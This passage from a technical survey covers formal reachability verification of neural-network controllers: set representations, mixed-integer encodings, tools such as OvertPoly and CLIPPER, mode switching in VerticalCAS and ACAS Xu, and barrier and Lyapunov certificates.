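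The tool NNV represents sets as star sets. A star set is a centre plus a combination of generators whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities. NNV can treat an unstable ReLU in two ways. It can split the set where the neuron's input is zero and continue with both parts, which is exact but can produce up to 2ᵏ sets for k unstable neurons. Or it can keep one set and confine the neuron to the triangle formed by the upper line and the two lower lines 0 and y. The triangle removes the need to choose α, but finding a range then requires solving a linear program.

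Hybrid zonotopes represent all the pieces as one set by adding variables restricted to −1 or +1 and linear equations that link the variables. One binary variable per unstable ReLU makes the representation exact. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* stores pairs of initial and later states this way, so the same set supports both forward and backward analysis. To limit the number of binary variables, the method ranks unstable neurons across all layers by the area of their triangles, |ℓ|u/2, and relaxes enough of them to stay within a fixed budget. In the exact version, the exponential difficulty moves to the final step, a mixed-integer program that checks whether the set contains an unsafe state.

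One can also write the network as a mixed-integer program from the start, without building a set. With r for the neuron's output and z for a variable that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ y, r ≤ uz, r ≤ y − ℓ(1 − z)

The constraints force r = y if z = 1, and force r = 0 and y ≤ 0 if z = 0. In the example, minimising and maximising x' under these constraints gives −0.5 and 0.3. Solvers first let z take fractional values, and the constraints then describe exactly the triangle of the star set.

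| Representation | Unstable ReLU | Sigmoid and tanh | What drives the cost | x' in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | range only | range only | very little | [−1.3, 1.1] |
| Linear bounds | two lines | two lines | backward passes | [−0.6875, 0.4875], or exact with α = 1 |
| Zonotope | two parallel lines | two parallel lines | number of generators | [−0.6875, 0.4875] |
| Polynomial zonotope | polynomial plus error | polynomial plus error | number of terms | [−0.625, 0.425] |
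| Star set | exact by cutting, or triangle | enclosed | number of sets, linear programs | exact |
| Hybrid zonotope | exact | enclosed | binary variables | exact |
| Mixed-integer program | exact | no exact encoding | binary variables | exact |

Triangles give the exact range here partly because this network has only one hidden layer and one input. In deeper networks, they lose precision too.

### OVERT and OvertPoly: the plant as a mixed-integer program

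*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) divides the tools into two families. Propagation-based tools such as CORA push a set through the network and the plant in turn. Combinatorial tools encode both as one problem and hand it to a solver. Propagation is usually faster and scales to more state variables, while the combinatorial approach is more precise. The boundary is not sharp. The paper counts Verisig as combinatorial because it models the network as a hybrid system, but Flow* then propagates Taylor models through that system.

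A combinatorial tool needs a piecewise linear description of the plant as well. OVERT provides one for functions of a single variable. It divides the function's input range where the curvature changes sign, then bounds each part with secants on one side and tangents on the other. It places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the function, and adding more breakpoints tightens the bounds.

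A plant's equations usually combine several variables. In the Unicycle benchmark, a simplified car, the position changes by speed times the cosine of the heading. OVERTVerify, the older tool, gives each operation in such a formula its own variable and leaves the solver to connect them. OvertPoly instead builds a polyhedral enclosure of the whole product, using a grid over the variables with a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It cuts each grid cell into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and interpolates linearly between their corners. The function must lie between the two resulting surfaces.

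For x² on the grid points 0, 1 and 2, the upper values can be 0, 1 and 4, and the lower values can be 0.25 less. To add two functions, OvertPoly adds their values at each grid point. To multiply them, it uses a cruder method that takes constant bounds on every cell, multiplies them as intervals and keeps the loosest result at each shared grid point. In a five-step Unicycle run, using McCormick envelopes instead shrank the final set by 56% and took about 20% more computing time.

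The solver then minimises and maximises each state variable. Concrete reachability does this at every step and passes on only the resulting box, which loses the relationships between variables. Symbolic reachability puts several steps into one program and computes a box only at the end. This avoids the wrapping effect between those steps, but the program grows with each one. For Unicycle, both tools alternated between the two methods, covering 50 steps in five symbolic runs of ten steps each.

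| Benchmark | OvertPoly, seconds | OVERTVerify, seconds | Extra volume of OvertPoly's final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 12 | 111 | 1.5% |
| TORA (cart with a rotating actuator) | 562 | 984 | 3.5% |
| Unicycle | 3,941 | 16,348 | 59% |

Part of OvertPoly's speedup comes from leaving out unneeded equations. In the cruise-control benchmark, each update depends on only two or three of the six state variables, and OvertPoly took 12 seconds with a graph of these dependencies and 186 seconds without it. On a six-variable model of aircraft attitude, OVERTVerify took more than three hours with three symbolic steps, while OvertPoly took less than that with 20. But OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger at 20 steps, so a run can finish without proving anything useful.

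How the network was trained mattered even more. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller to imitate a conventional one, keeping the same architecture of three hidden layers of 100 neurons. OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to 2, and halving or doubling the number of neurons changed the new time by about a second at most. The original network had 126 unstable neurons when the tool estimated ℓ and u with its default method, and 53 with CROWN. The Unicycle network has 500 neurons, but only five were unstable, so the plant accounts for most of the verification work there.

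### Working backwards from the target

FaBRIC builds on OvertPoly and divides the horizon, running most steps forwards from the starting states and the last few backwards from the target. To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, it must show that the forward sets contain none and that the last forward set contains no state that could reach one in the remaining steps.

Backward analysis is circular because bounding the neurons requires a range for x, which is the unknown. The tool can start from the system's whole operating domain, but this gives loose bounds. For linear plants, an earlier algorithm, DRIP, tightens the bounds by computing a box of possible predecessors and repeating the computation with that box as the new domain.

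Suppose we want all states in the lower mode of the example that can reach [−0.1, 0.1] in one step. On the domain [−1, 0.6], the parallel bounds give x' ∈ 0.5x ± 0.1875, so x must lie in [−0.575, 0.575]. On this smaller domain the error term shrinks to 0.14375, and x must lie in [−0.4875, 0.4875]. If we keep repeating this, the interval converges to [−0.4, 0.4]. The true answer is [−0.2, 0.2], so repetition tightens the interval but does not make it exact.

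Akinwande and colleagues used polyhedral enclosures to extend this to nonlinear plants. For the attitude model, repeating the computation shrank the volume of the set of possible predecessors by a factor of about 200. In six dimensions, this is equivalent to making a box about 2.4 times narrower in each direction.

Proving that a system reaches a goal requires an inner set, which contains only states certain to get there. The paper's most successful method samples points from the outer set, keeps those that forward analysis shows will reach the goal, and fits a box inside the region they span. A forward analysis of the whole box must then confirm that every state in it reaches the goal, since states between the samples might not. For the attitude model, computing five steps this way took about an hour and a half.

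On Unicycle, FaBRIC proved the reach and avoid properties in 521 to 793 seconds in total, depending on network size, while a forward analysis that proves both at once took 1,158 to 2,928 seconds. FaBRIC analyzed only three of the 50 steps backwards, so the last few steps presumably account for much of the forward analysis's time. On TORA, FaBRIC took 17 to 26 seconds and forward analysis took two or three. On the attitude model, FaBRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis overall. So far the method has been clearly faster on one of three systems, and the user has to choose where to divide the horizon.

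### Branch and bound

When bounds are too loose to settle a question, a tool can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, splitting [−1, 0.6] at 0 makes both neurons stable in each half, so the linear bounds become exact. Even plain intervals then suffice, giving [−1, 0.5] for the negative half and [−0.3, 0.6] for the positive half. Branch and bound repeats this process, discarding every part that the bounds prove safe and splitting the rest.

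α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries a single bounding pass. Only if both fail does it start to split. A simple rule is to halve the widest input. A usually better one multiplies each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halves the input with the largest product, since that input contributes most to the looseness. If time runs out with parts left over, the answer is "unknown".

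Splitting inputs takes much more computation when there are many state variables, as it does for dReal. The alternative is to split on a neuron, treating positive and negative values of its input y as separate cases. Since y generally combines many variables, the cut runs diagonally through the box, and a method that minimises over boxes cannot use it directly. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a correction for this. On the branch where y ≥ 0, subtracting βy from a quantity, for any β ≥ 0, cannot increase it. A lower bound on the difference over the whole box is therefore also a lower bound on the original quantity over the branch.

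On the branch x ≥ 0 of the example, the box is still [−1, 0.6]. The first neuron equals x, and setting α = 0 for the second gives x' ≥ 0.5x, so the lower bound over the box is −0.5. Subtracting βx with β = 0.5 raises the bound to 0, the true minimum on the branch. α,β-CROWN adjusts β along with α by gradient steps.

### CLIPPER: one graph for plant and network

Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound on linear relaxations, which suggests that the combinatorial tools and the network verifiers could be combined. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in *Closing the Loop* in September 2026, combines them. It unrolls the closed loop into a single graph with a copy of the network and the plant for every control step. It describes the nonlinear parts of the plant with polyhedral enclosures and propagates CROWN-style bounds through the whole graph on a graphics card. The network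 no longer needs an exact encoding, so it can use sigmoid and tanh activations.

An enclosure has many linear pieces, but bound propagation needs one line above and one below. For each line, CLIPPER picks a slope and shifts the line until it clears the enclosure at every grid point. For the enclosure of x² described earlier, a slope of 2 gives the bounds 2x − 1.25 and 2x. The bounds are sound for any slope, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes by gradient steps, just as α-CROWN tunes α. If the band of 1.25 is too wide, CLIPPER can split the domain at the grid point 1. Slopes of 1 and 3 on the two halves then reduce the band to 0.25, the width of the enclosure. Reducing it further requires a finer grid.

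CLIPPER first computes a box for every step. The boxes set the ranges over which it relaxes the plant and the network. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it computes linear bounds through several steps at once, which preserves the connections between variables and between steps. If these bounds don't prove the property either, it starts splitting.

CLIPPER can split on neurons or on states. A neuron split works as in α,β-CROWN. A state split divides either the starting set or the state at any later step. Verifiers for standalone networks have no equivalent to splitting at a later step. If the enclosures at step 15 are loose, dividing the state at that step tightens them directly, whereas dividing the starting set tightens them only through 15 steps of accumulated error. CLIPPER recomputes the later boxes for each part. Every trajectory passes through at least one part, so proving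 all parts safe proves the whole safe. If a cut misses the grid lines, CLIPPER extends the enclosures to the nearest grid lines, so the parts may overlap. To choose a split, it uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate would improve the final bound.

The first ablation compares CLIPPER's single-line relaxation of a whole product with relaxing speed, cosine and multiplication separately and combining the results. On Unicycle at step 15, CLIPPER's method took 12 seconds instead of 88 but gave a set with 3.4 times the volume. In four dimensions, that is about 35% more width per direction, a modest loss for a sevenfold gain in speed.

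The second ablation compares splits at any step with splits of the starting set only, allowing 96 parts in each case:

| Benchmark | Splits at any step | Starting set only |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, final volume | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle, seconds | 108 | 86 |
| Attitude control, final volume | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control, seconds | 2,619 | 2,272 |

Splitting only the starting set leaves the final box 8 or 9% wider per direction on average, but takes 13 to 20% less time. The experiment held the number of parts equal, not the time, and the time saved could be used to split the starting set further. The advantage of later splits is therefore plausible but small on this evidence.

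CLIPPER never split a neuron, so there is no ablation of neuron splits. On the competition benchmarks, the plant caused most of the looseness, and in Unicycle only seven of the 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. CLIPPER also made no neuron splits on an emergency braking system with a convolutional network, although 2,752 of the 10,000 cells in the system's state space remained undecided. Akinwande and colleagues expect those cells to need neuron splits, so the rule for choosing between the two kinds of split may be flawed.

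## Switching between modes

CLIPPER splits a set of states when its bounds are too loose. A guard forces a split even when the bounds are exact, because the states on either side of the guard follow different update equations.

### Cutting a set at a guard

In the two-mode example, cutting the starting interval [−1, 1] at the guard gives [−0.5, 0.3] and (0.48, 0.8] after one step. The second piece straddles the guard at 0.6 too, so the next step needs another cut. The tool can keep all the pieces, or it can merge them after every step into the smallest interval that contains them:

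| Step | Separate pieces | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.3], (0.48, 0.8] | [−0.5, 0.8] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.15], (0.24, 0.3], (0.48, 0.64] | [−0.25, 0.64] |
| 3 | [−0.125, 0.075], (0.12, 0.15], (0.24, 0.3], (0.48, 0.512] | [−0.125, 0.512] |
| 4 | [−0.0625, 0.0375], (0.06, 0.075], (0.12, 0.15], (0.24, 0.256] | [−0.0625, 0.256] |

With m modes and T steps there are up to m^T mode sequences, each with its own piece. The example produces only four of the 16 possible sequences over four steps, because every state lies below 0.6 from step 3 on and the pieces are no longer cut. In a system that keeps crossing its guards, such as a thermostat, the cutting continues.

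Merging keeps one set per step but adds unreachable states, here everything between 0.3 and 0.48 after the first step. This doesn't affect the safety result in the table, because the ends of the merged intervals are exact and only the ends matter for the safety limit of 1.2. In other systems, merging can cause a false alarm. Suppose the system starts from the two pieces in the first row, and its network has the narrow spike from the first section, centred on x = 0.3005. Neither the two pieces nor any later states touch the spike, but the merged interval [−0.5, 0.8] contains it, so the tool has to allow for a next state of 2.15, which is above the limit.

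### dReach, Flow* and continuous time

dReach searches for one mode sequence that leads to an unsafe state and never builds the reachable set. Gao and colleagues count this as an advantage over tools that maintain the complete set. There is nothing to merge, so merging cannot cause a false alarm, but an unsat answer requires the solver to rule out every sequence. It can often rule out many at once. In the example, the lower mode never leads to a state above 0.6, so the upper mode can't follow it. That fact alone leaves seven of the 64 sequences over six steps.

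Flow* does build the set, so it has to intersect a Taylor model with the guard, and the exact intersection is usually not a Taylor model. Chen and colleagues' 2012 paper on Taylor model flowpipes describes two ways to approximate it. The first, domain contraction, shrinks the range of starting states to those that can satisfy the guard. The piece (0.48, 0.8] is 0.8x₀ with x₀ in (0.6, 1], and only values of x₀ above 0.75 lead to states above 0.6, so contraction gives the exact answer. With two variables, contraction may remove nothing. If x and y both range over [0, 1] and the guard is x + y ≥ 1, every value of x and every value of y occurs in some state that satisfies the guard, so contraction keeps the whole square, although half of it fails the guard. The second method converts the Taylor model into a simpler shape, such as a polyhedron, and intersects that with the guard, which loses some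 of the dependence on the starting state. Flow* can also merge the pieces that make the same jump into one box or parallelotope.

Switching is harder to handle in continuous time because trajectories reach the guard at different moments. Suppose the thermostat's heater is off and the temperature is between 20 and 21. The coolest trajectory falls to 19, where the heater may come on, after 0.51 time units. The warmest falls to 18, where the heater must come on, after 1.54. With flowpipe segments 0.1 long, eleven segments contain states in which the switch can happen, and each gives a separate starting set for the "on" mode. If the next two switches also span eleven segments each, the tool has 11³ = 1,331 sets to follow, which is a strong reason to merge them at each switch. In discrete time the moment of switching is known, and cutting an interval at a single guard gives at most two pieces.

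### Switches inside the controller

A ReLU is a two-mode system with its guard at zero, but its two pieces meet there, so an enclosure does not have to cover a jump. The triangle around the kink shrinks as the input range narrows.

When a controller picks the highest-scoring of several actions, its output jumps where the winning action changes. Suppose that the action −0.5 has score x, the action +0.5 has score −x, and the plant adds the winning action to x. The interval [−0.01, 0.01] then becomes [−0.5, −0.49] and [0.49, 0.5]. Merging these gives an interval of width 1, and starting from a narrower interval around zero barely changes that width. Splitting the states more finely tightens most bounds, but it helps here only if the tool also keeps the two outcomes separate.

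The tool must first determine which actions the network can select. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to check, for each cell and action, whether the action scores highest at any state in the cell. They then assume that the controller can take any such action from anywhere in the cell. The reachable set at each step is a list of cells, so pieces that land in the same cell merge automatically, and the list can never be longer than the number of cells in the grid.

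Julian and Kochenderfer tried this on Mountain Car with three possible actions and 341,523 cells. Fewer than 1% of the cells allowed more than one action. Testing 100 random points per cell missed an action in one cell, which would have left a gap in the proof. The verifier ReluVal found the missing action and took 73 seconds, compared with 173 for sampling. With the complete list, they proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting state. However, if the enlarged set of a cell's successors overlaps the cell itself, the analysis keeps that cell forever, even if the real car always leaves it. They had to subdivide such cells, mostly where the car moves slowly, until the overlap disappeared.

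### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

VerticalCAS combines these difficulties, since the top-scoring advisory determines which of its nine networks runs next and the pilot can respond in several ways. The networks replace a large table of scores. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that this cut storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB while giving the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time, and that nine small networks run faster than one large one.

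Choosing among nine advisories at each of ten steps would give about 3.5 billion mode sequences, but far fewer can occur because the system restricts which advisories can follow one another. In the version that *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes, for example, a strong climb advisory cannot directly follow "clear of conflict".

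The pilot's choices further increase the number of paths. In the competition, the pilot may accelerate vertically by −g/8, 0 or g/8 after "clear of conflict", where g is the acceleration of gravity. After four of the other advisories, the pilot may choose g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 in the advised direction. After the four that strengthen an earlier advisory, the only choice is g/3. A pilot who already complies with a repeated advisory does not accelerate. Ten steps therefore allow at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of accelerations.

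The aircraft with VerticalCAS starts 129 to 133 feet above the other and descending towards its altitude, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The specification requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds, for every choice the pilot can make.

CORA and JuliaReach have no native support for multiple controllers in discrete time, so their developers wrote custom algorithms for this benchmark. The competition allows tools that can't efficiently cover all the pilot's choices to fix a single rule, and all the reported runs did so. Either the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closer together. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

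| Initial descent rate, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both rules, while JuliaReach ran only the middle one. Their results agreed wherever they ran the same rule, and no run took more than 0.4 seconds.

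The failures at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second provide little information about the networks. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second loses 51 feet in two seconds. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows, g/3, recovers only 21.5 feet of that, leaving the aircraft 99.5 feet apart, so no advisory could have prevented the violation. At 28.5 feet per second, a violation is unavoidable from every starting altitude.

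A falsified run refutes the full specification, since the pilot is free to follow either rule, so three of the four descent rates are shown to be unsafe. At the fourth, 19.5, the runs verify only two of up to 59,049 acceleration sequences, and the full specification remains open. Verifying the "worst" rule does not cover the other sequences, because the rule picks the worst acceleration one step at a time. An acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now may trigger a climb advisory early, whereas a milder one may delay the advisory and leave them closer in the end.

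CORA needed 0.118 seconds for the worst-case run at 19.5. At that speed, checking every sequence separately would take about two hours, although some sequences may be harder to check. The obstacle is therefore probably more a lack of software than of computing power. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the advisory is unique, so it never had to follow two advisories from one set in the runs it verified. The starting altitudes span only four feet, and a wider range would be more likely to cross a boundary between advisories.

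### Covering every pilot and every encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer, whose paper introduced this version of VerticalCAS, had already covered much more in 2019. They let the pilot choose any acceleration within the permitted ranges, not just three values, and started from every altitude and climb rate in the system's operating range, 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Their grid had 3.65 million cells, and finding the possible advisories took 32.8 million queries and 175 processor-hours. They proved that the aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation is lost.

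This is compatible with the competition's failures because the two specifications differ. Julian and Kochenderfer check the vertical distance only when it matters for a collision. The competition checks it over a ten-second period when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a "falsified" run there is not a near-collision.

Their proof fails if the pilot may accelerate by up to g/2. It also fails if the pilot may take up to three seconds to react and follow any recent advisory in the meantime. With this delay, the analysis has to track several past advisories for each cell. A pilot told to descend may still be climbing and end up above the intruder. VerticalCAS then switches to a climb advisory, but the pilot may by now be acting on the old one and descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft nearly collide. Forbidding more than one reversal of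 direction restored the proof. These results assume that the intruder flies level. The networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also take the intruder's climb rate as an input.

ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, issues turn advisories and switches among 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until vertical separation ends. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) round the state to a grid before it enters the network, so that each grid cell has exactly one advisory. Their algorithm works backwards from collisions. It computes the exact set of states one second earlier and runs the networks on every cell the set touches. If all the cells produce the advisory that leads to the collision, the algorithm keeps the set whole. Otherwise, it splits the set along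 the grid lines and continues only with the parts in cells that produce that advisory.

Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into 1.27 million pieces and found unsafe encounters within a minute. The encounters were real, since the original networks without rounding produced them too. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when ACAS Xu turned it back. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the relative angle wrapped from −π to π. They suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the collision. Such cases are hard to find by random simulation, which produced a collision about once in 21 million runs when vertical separation was changing.

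For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the algorithm proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof does not cover the unrounded networks, and it assumes perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. At 964 feet per second, a collision was possible.

Verification tools have supported branching paths natively since at least 2020. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that allows several networks in one controller and finitely many next states at each step, which fits the competition's three accelerations but not a continuous range. The method can encode separate paths as separate mixed-integer programs, solve them in parallel and stop at the first violation. It is sound and complete for ReLU networks, piecewise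 linear plants and a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues tested it on a variant of VerticalCAS. Their tool, VenMAS, entered earlier rounds of the competition but not the 2026 round.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this approach to several agents, networks with memory, and temporal properties with or without a time limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) directly handles modes, resets, and both forced and controlled switches, but its method is for designing a safe controller, not verifying a trained network.

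Another option is to avoid following paths. Earlier researchers had proved that, in vertical collision avoidance, any choice the controller makes within a certain range is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on that result, so the remaining task is to check that the networks' advisories always stay within the range. This check requires no analysis of the aircraft's motion, and the guarantee has no time limit.

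## Proofs for unlimited time: barrier and Lyapunov functions

The aircraft guarantee at the end of the previous section has no time limit because it rests on checking single decisions from every state in a set. Barrier functions apply the same idea to other systems. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state, and the sign of that number separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In discrete time, with x' for the next state, B must satisfy

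- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 (the step condition)

The system starts where B ≤ 0, and the step condition keeps it there for one step. The same condition applies to each new state, so by induction the system never reaches an unsafe state. The states with B ≤ 0 form a positively invariant set, as defined in the first section.

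For the two-mode example, take B(x) = x² − 1. Starting states lie in [−1, 1], where B(x) ≤ 0. Unsafe states have |x| > 1.2, so B(x) > 0.44. The next state x' is either 0.5x or 0.8x, so x'² ≤ 0.64x². If x² ≤ 1, then B(x') ≤ −0.36, so the step condition holds.

A tool has to derive this result from the ReLUs and the guard, but it needs to analyze only one step. The parallel linear bounds on the network put x' in [−0.6875, 0.4875] in the lower mode. In the upper mode no neuron is unstable, so the bounds are exact and x' lies between 0.48 and 0.8. Both ranges are inside [−1, 1], so this one-step calculation proves safety for unlimited time. Plain interval bounds give [−1.3, 1.1] in the lower mode, which extends outside [−1, 1], so they don't prove safety.

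### What the missing horizon costs

A reachability proof for 50 steps carries enclosure errors from each step into the next. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) cite the risk that these errors explode as a reason to prefer barrier functions. A barrier proof carries no errors between steps, but it requires finding a suitable B, and the step condition must hold at every state with B ≤ 0, including states the system never visits.

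The network with the narrow spike at x = 0.3005 shows why this matters. Let the system start from [−0.5, 0.3] and (0.48, 0.8]. No trajectory touches the spike, so the system is safe. Yet any quadratic B that is negative or zero on both pieces, and positive on both unsafe sides, is also negative or zero between the pieces. There the spike sends the state to 2.15, so the step condition fails for every quadratic. The polynomial

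B(x) = (x + 0.5)(x − 0.3)(x − 0.48)(x − 0.8)

works, because it is positive between 0.3 and 0.48. A failed search may therefore mean only that the candidates were too simple, which is one reason to use neural networks as barrier functions.

For a system with several modes, the tool checks the step condition once for each mode's update equation. If no single B works for all modes, each mode can have its own B. The step condition then compares the old mode's B before the step with the new mode's B after it.

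Most of the published experiments use continuous time, where the step condition becomes ∇B · f < 0 wherever B = 0, meaning that B must be decreasing wherever a trajectory touches the boundary. Checking the boundary is enough because a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing it. A discrete-time state can jump over the boundary, as it does from the spike, so a discrete-time check must also cover the inside of the set. The continuous-time experiments below also assume that the controller updates continuously, so their certificates do not directly cover a sample-and-hold controller.

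### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Li and colleagues ask for a decrease by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

In the example, V(x) = x² satisfies this condition with κ = 0.36. Checking a single step is again enough, because applying the one-step bound k times gives a V of at most 0.64^k times its starting value.

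For most systems the decrease holds only in some region, and the proof no longer covers a trajectory that leaves it. α,β-CROWN also works only on boxes, while the natural region is a sublevel set, meaning all states where V is below some level ρ. Li and colleagues deal with both problems by checking, for every x in a box, that

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and x' is in the box

If a state in the box has V below ρ, its successor is also in the box and has no higher V, so the successor is in the same sublevel set. The same holds for every later state. All states in this sublevel set belong to the region of attraction. If the set also contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, V − ρ is a barrier function and proves safety as well. The function x² − 1 from above has this form, with V = x² and ρ = 1.

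Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that a system can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions and still travel arbitrarily far before it returns. The choice of level matters for safety because only a level set that fits inside the checked region limits how far the system travels.

The check extends to disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in a step, so that V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ν, the system stays within level ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. With V = |x| in the example, κ is 0.2, so [−1, 1] remains invariant even if a disturbance shifts the state by up to 0.2 at every step.

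### The hole around the equilibrium

Numerical tools cannot confirm the required decrease near the equilibrium, where it shrinks to zero. In the example, V = x² falls by 0.75x² per step close to zero. To verify the decrease, dReal searches for a state with V(x') − V(x) ≥ 0, which its tolerance weakens to V(x') − V(x) ≥ −δ. With δ = 0.001, every state with |x| below about 0.037 satisfies the weakened formula, so dReal may return δ-sat even though V is a valid Lyapunov function. Making δ a thousand times smaller shrinks this region only by a factor of about 32. Linear bounds also fail near the equilibrium. The change in V is zero at that point, so no upper bound over a box containing it can be negative, however small the box.

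The usual remedy is to leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of the check. Chang and colleagues do this and regard disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. That is reasonable for most machines, but the proof then does not cover what the system does after it enters the ball.

Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, answer this for discrete time by requiring V to fall by more than a fixed amount ζ at every step outside a ball of radius ε. V is positive outside the ball, so a trajectory must enter it within about V(x(0))/ζ steps, or V would become negative. For the example with ε = 0.04, ζ can be just under 0.0012, which gives a limit of about 830 steps from x = 1. The trajectory actually takes seven steps, so the bound is valid but very loose.

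A trajectory may leave the ball again. If the plant, the controller and V all have Lipschitz constants, and the controller's output at the equilibrium is nearly right, one step cannot carry the trajectory far, and the decrease in V then brings it back. Wu and colleagues prove that the trajectory returns to the ball infinitely often and eventually stays in a neighbourhood that can be made as small as desired by choosing ε small enough. Requiring a Lipschitz constant excludes plants whose update jumps at a guard, including the example, which jumps at 0.6.

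A barrier function largely avoids the difficulty, since it does not have to decrease at the equilibrium, only to keep its sign.

### Learning from counterexamples

Many recent tools find B or V with a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner fits a candidate to sampled states, and a verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. Any such state goes into the training data, and the learner fits a new candidate. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists, but it is not guaranteed to end.

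For the network with the spike, the first candidate might be x² − 0.64. The verifier returns x = 0.3005, where the candidate is negative and the next state is unsafe. The learner then has to make B positive at that point, which leads it towards a shape like the degree-4 polynomial. The verifier is useful here because random samples would rarely hit a spike 0.0008 wide.

Chang and colleagues use dReal as the verifier. Their learner minimizes the average violation over sampled states, which they call the Lyapunov risk:

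max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)²

dReal then looks for a state outside the small ball where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. A δ-sat answer may be a false alarm, but this does no harm, because it only adds a training point. The loop stops on unsat, which is exact. Here dReal helps to find a design without the result resting on δ-sat.

V is a tanh network because the check requires its derivative. The controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear design, and Chang and colleagues say the controller is almost always linear in practice. So the neural network in this study is mainly the certificate, not a component of the system. For drone landing, path following and balancing robots, they report much larger certified regions of attraction than standard methods. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) reports a 600% improvement over LQR in some cases.

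### dReal as the checker for neural controllers

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) verified neural controllers. The plant is a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its two state variables are its distance from a straight path and its angle to that path. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and π/16 radians of its direction, and must always stay within 5 units of the path and within just under 90 degrees of its direction.

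A linear program picks a candidate, a quadratic function W that is positive and decreases along simulated runs. dReal then checks that W decreases everywhere between the starting set and the unsafe set, and each counterexample becomes the starting point of a new simulation. Once the check succeeds, the method looks for a level ℓ such that the ellipse W = ℓ encloses the starting set and avoids the unsafe set. Two more dReal queries confirm these two properties, and W − ℓ is then the barrier function. The equilibrium lies inside the starting set, where W does not have to decrease, so the method need not exclude a region around the equilibrium.

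The controllers have one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Averages over 30 runs include:

| Neurons | One dReal query on the decrease, seconds | Whole procedure, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 55 |
| 100 | 4 | 35 |
| 300 | 380 | 746 |
| 500 | 379 | 643 |
| 700 | 19 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 153 |

A thousand neurons is a lot for dReal, given how quickly the formula grows when a network runs over many steps. The barrier query, however, evaluates the network only once, and dReal only has to divide a two-dimensional region. The running times vary so much that the number of neurons hardly predicts them.

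Zhao and colleagues used the same car but trained the controller and the barrier function together, with 5 and 10 neurons. They sampled states on a 256 × 256 grid instead of simulating trajectories, then checked the result with an SMT solver. The learned controllers were usually safe but sometimes stabilized the car badly, since the barrier conditions concern only safety. Zhao and colleagues therefore added training terms for stability.

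More recently, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* used dReal to confirm the Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. The Lyapunov function V also decreases outside the largest certified sublevel set, so the true region of attraction is probably larger than the guaranteed one.

### Certificates in discrete time

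Discrete time removes the derivative, so V can be a ReLU network. But the decrease condition now compares V at two points:

V(f(x, N(x))) − V(x) < 0

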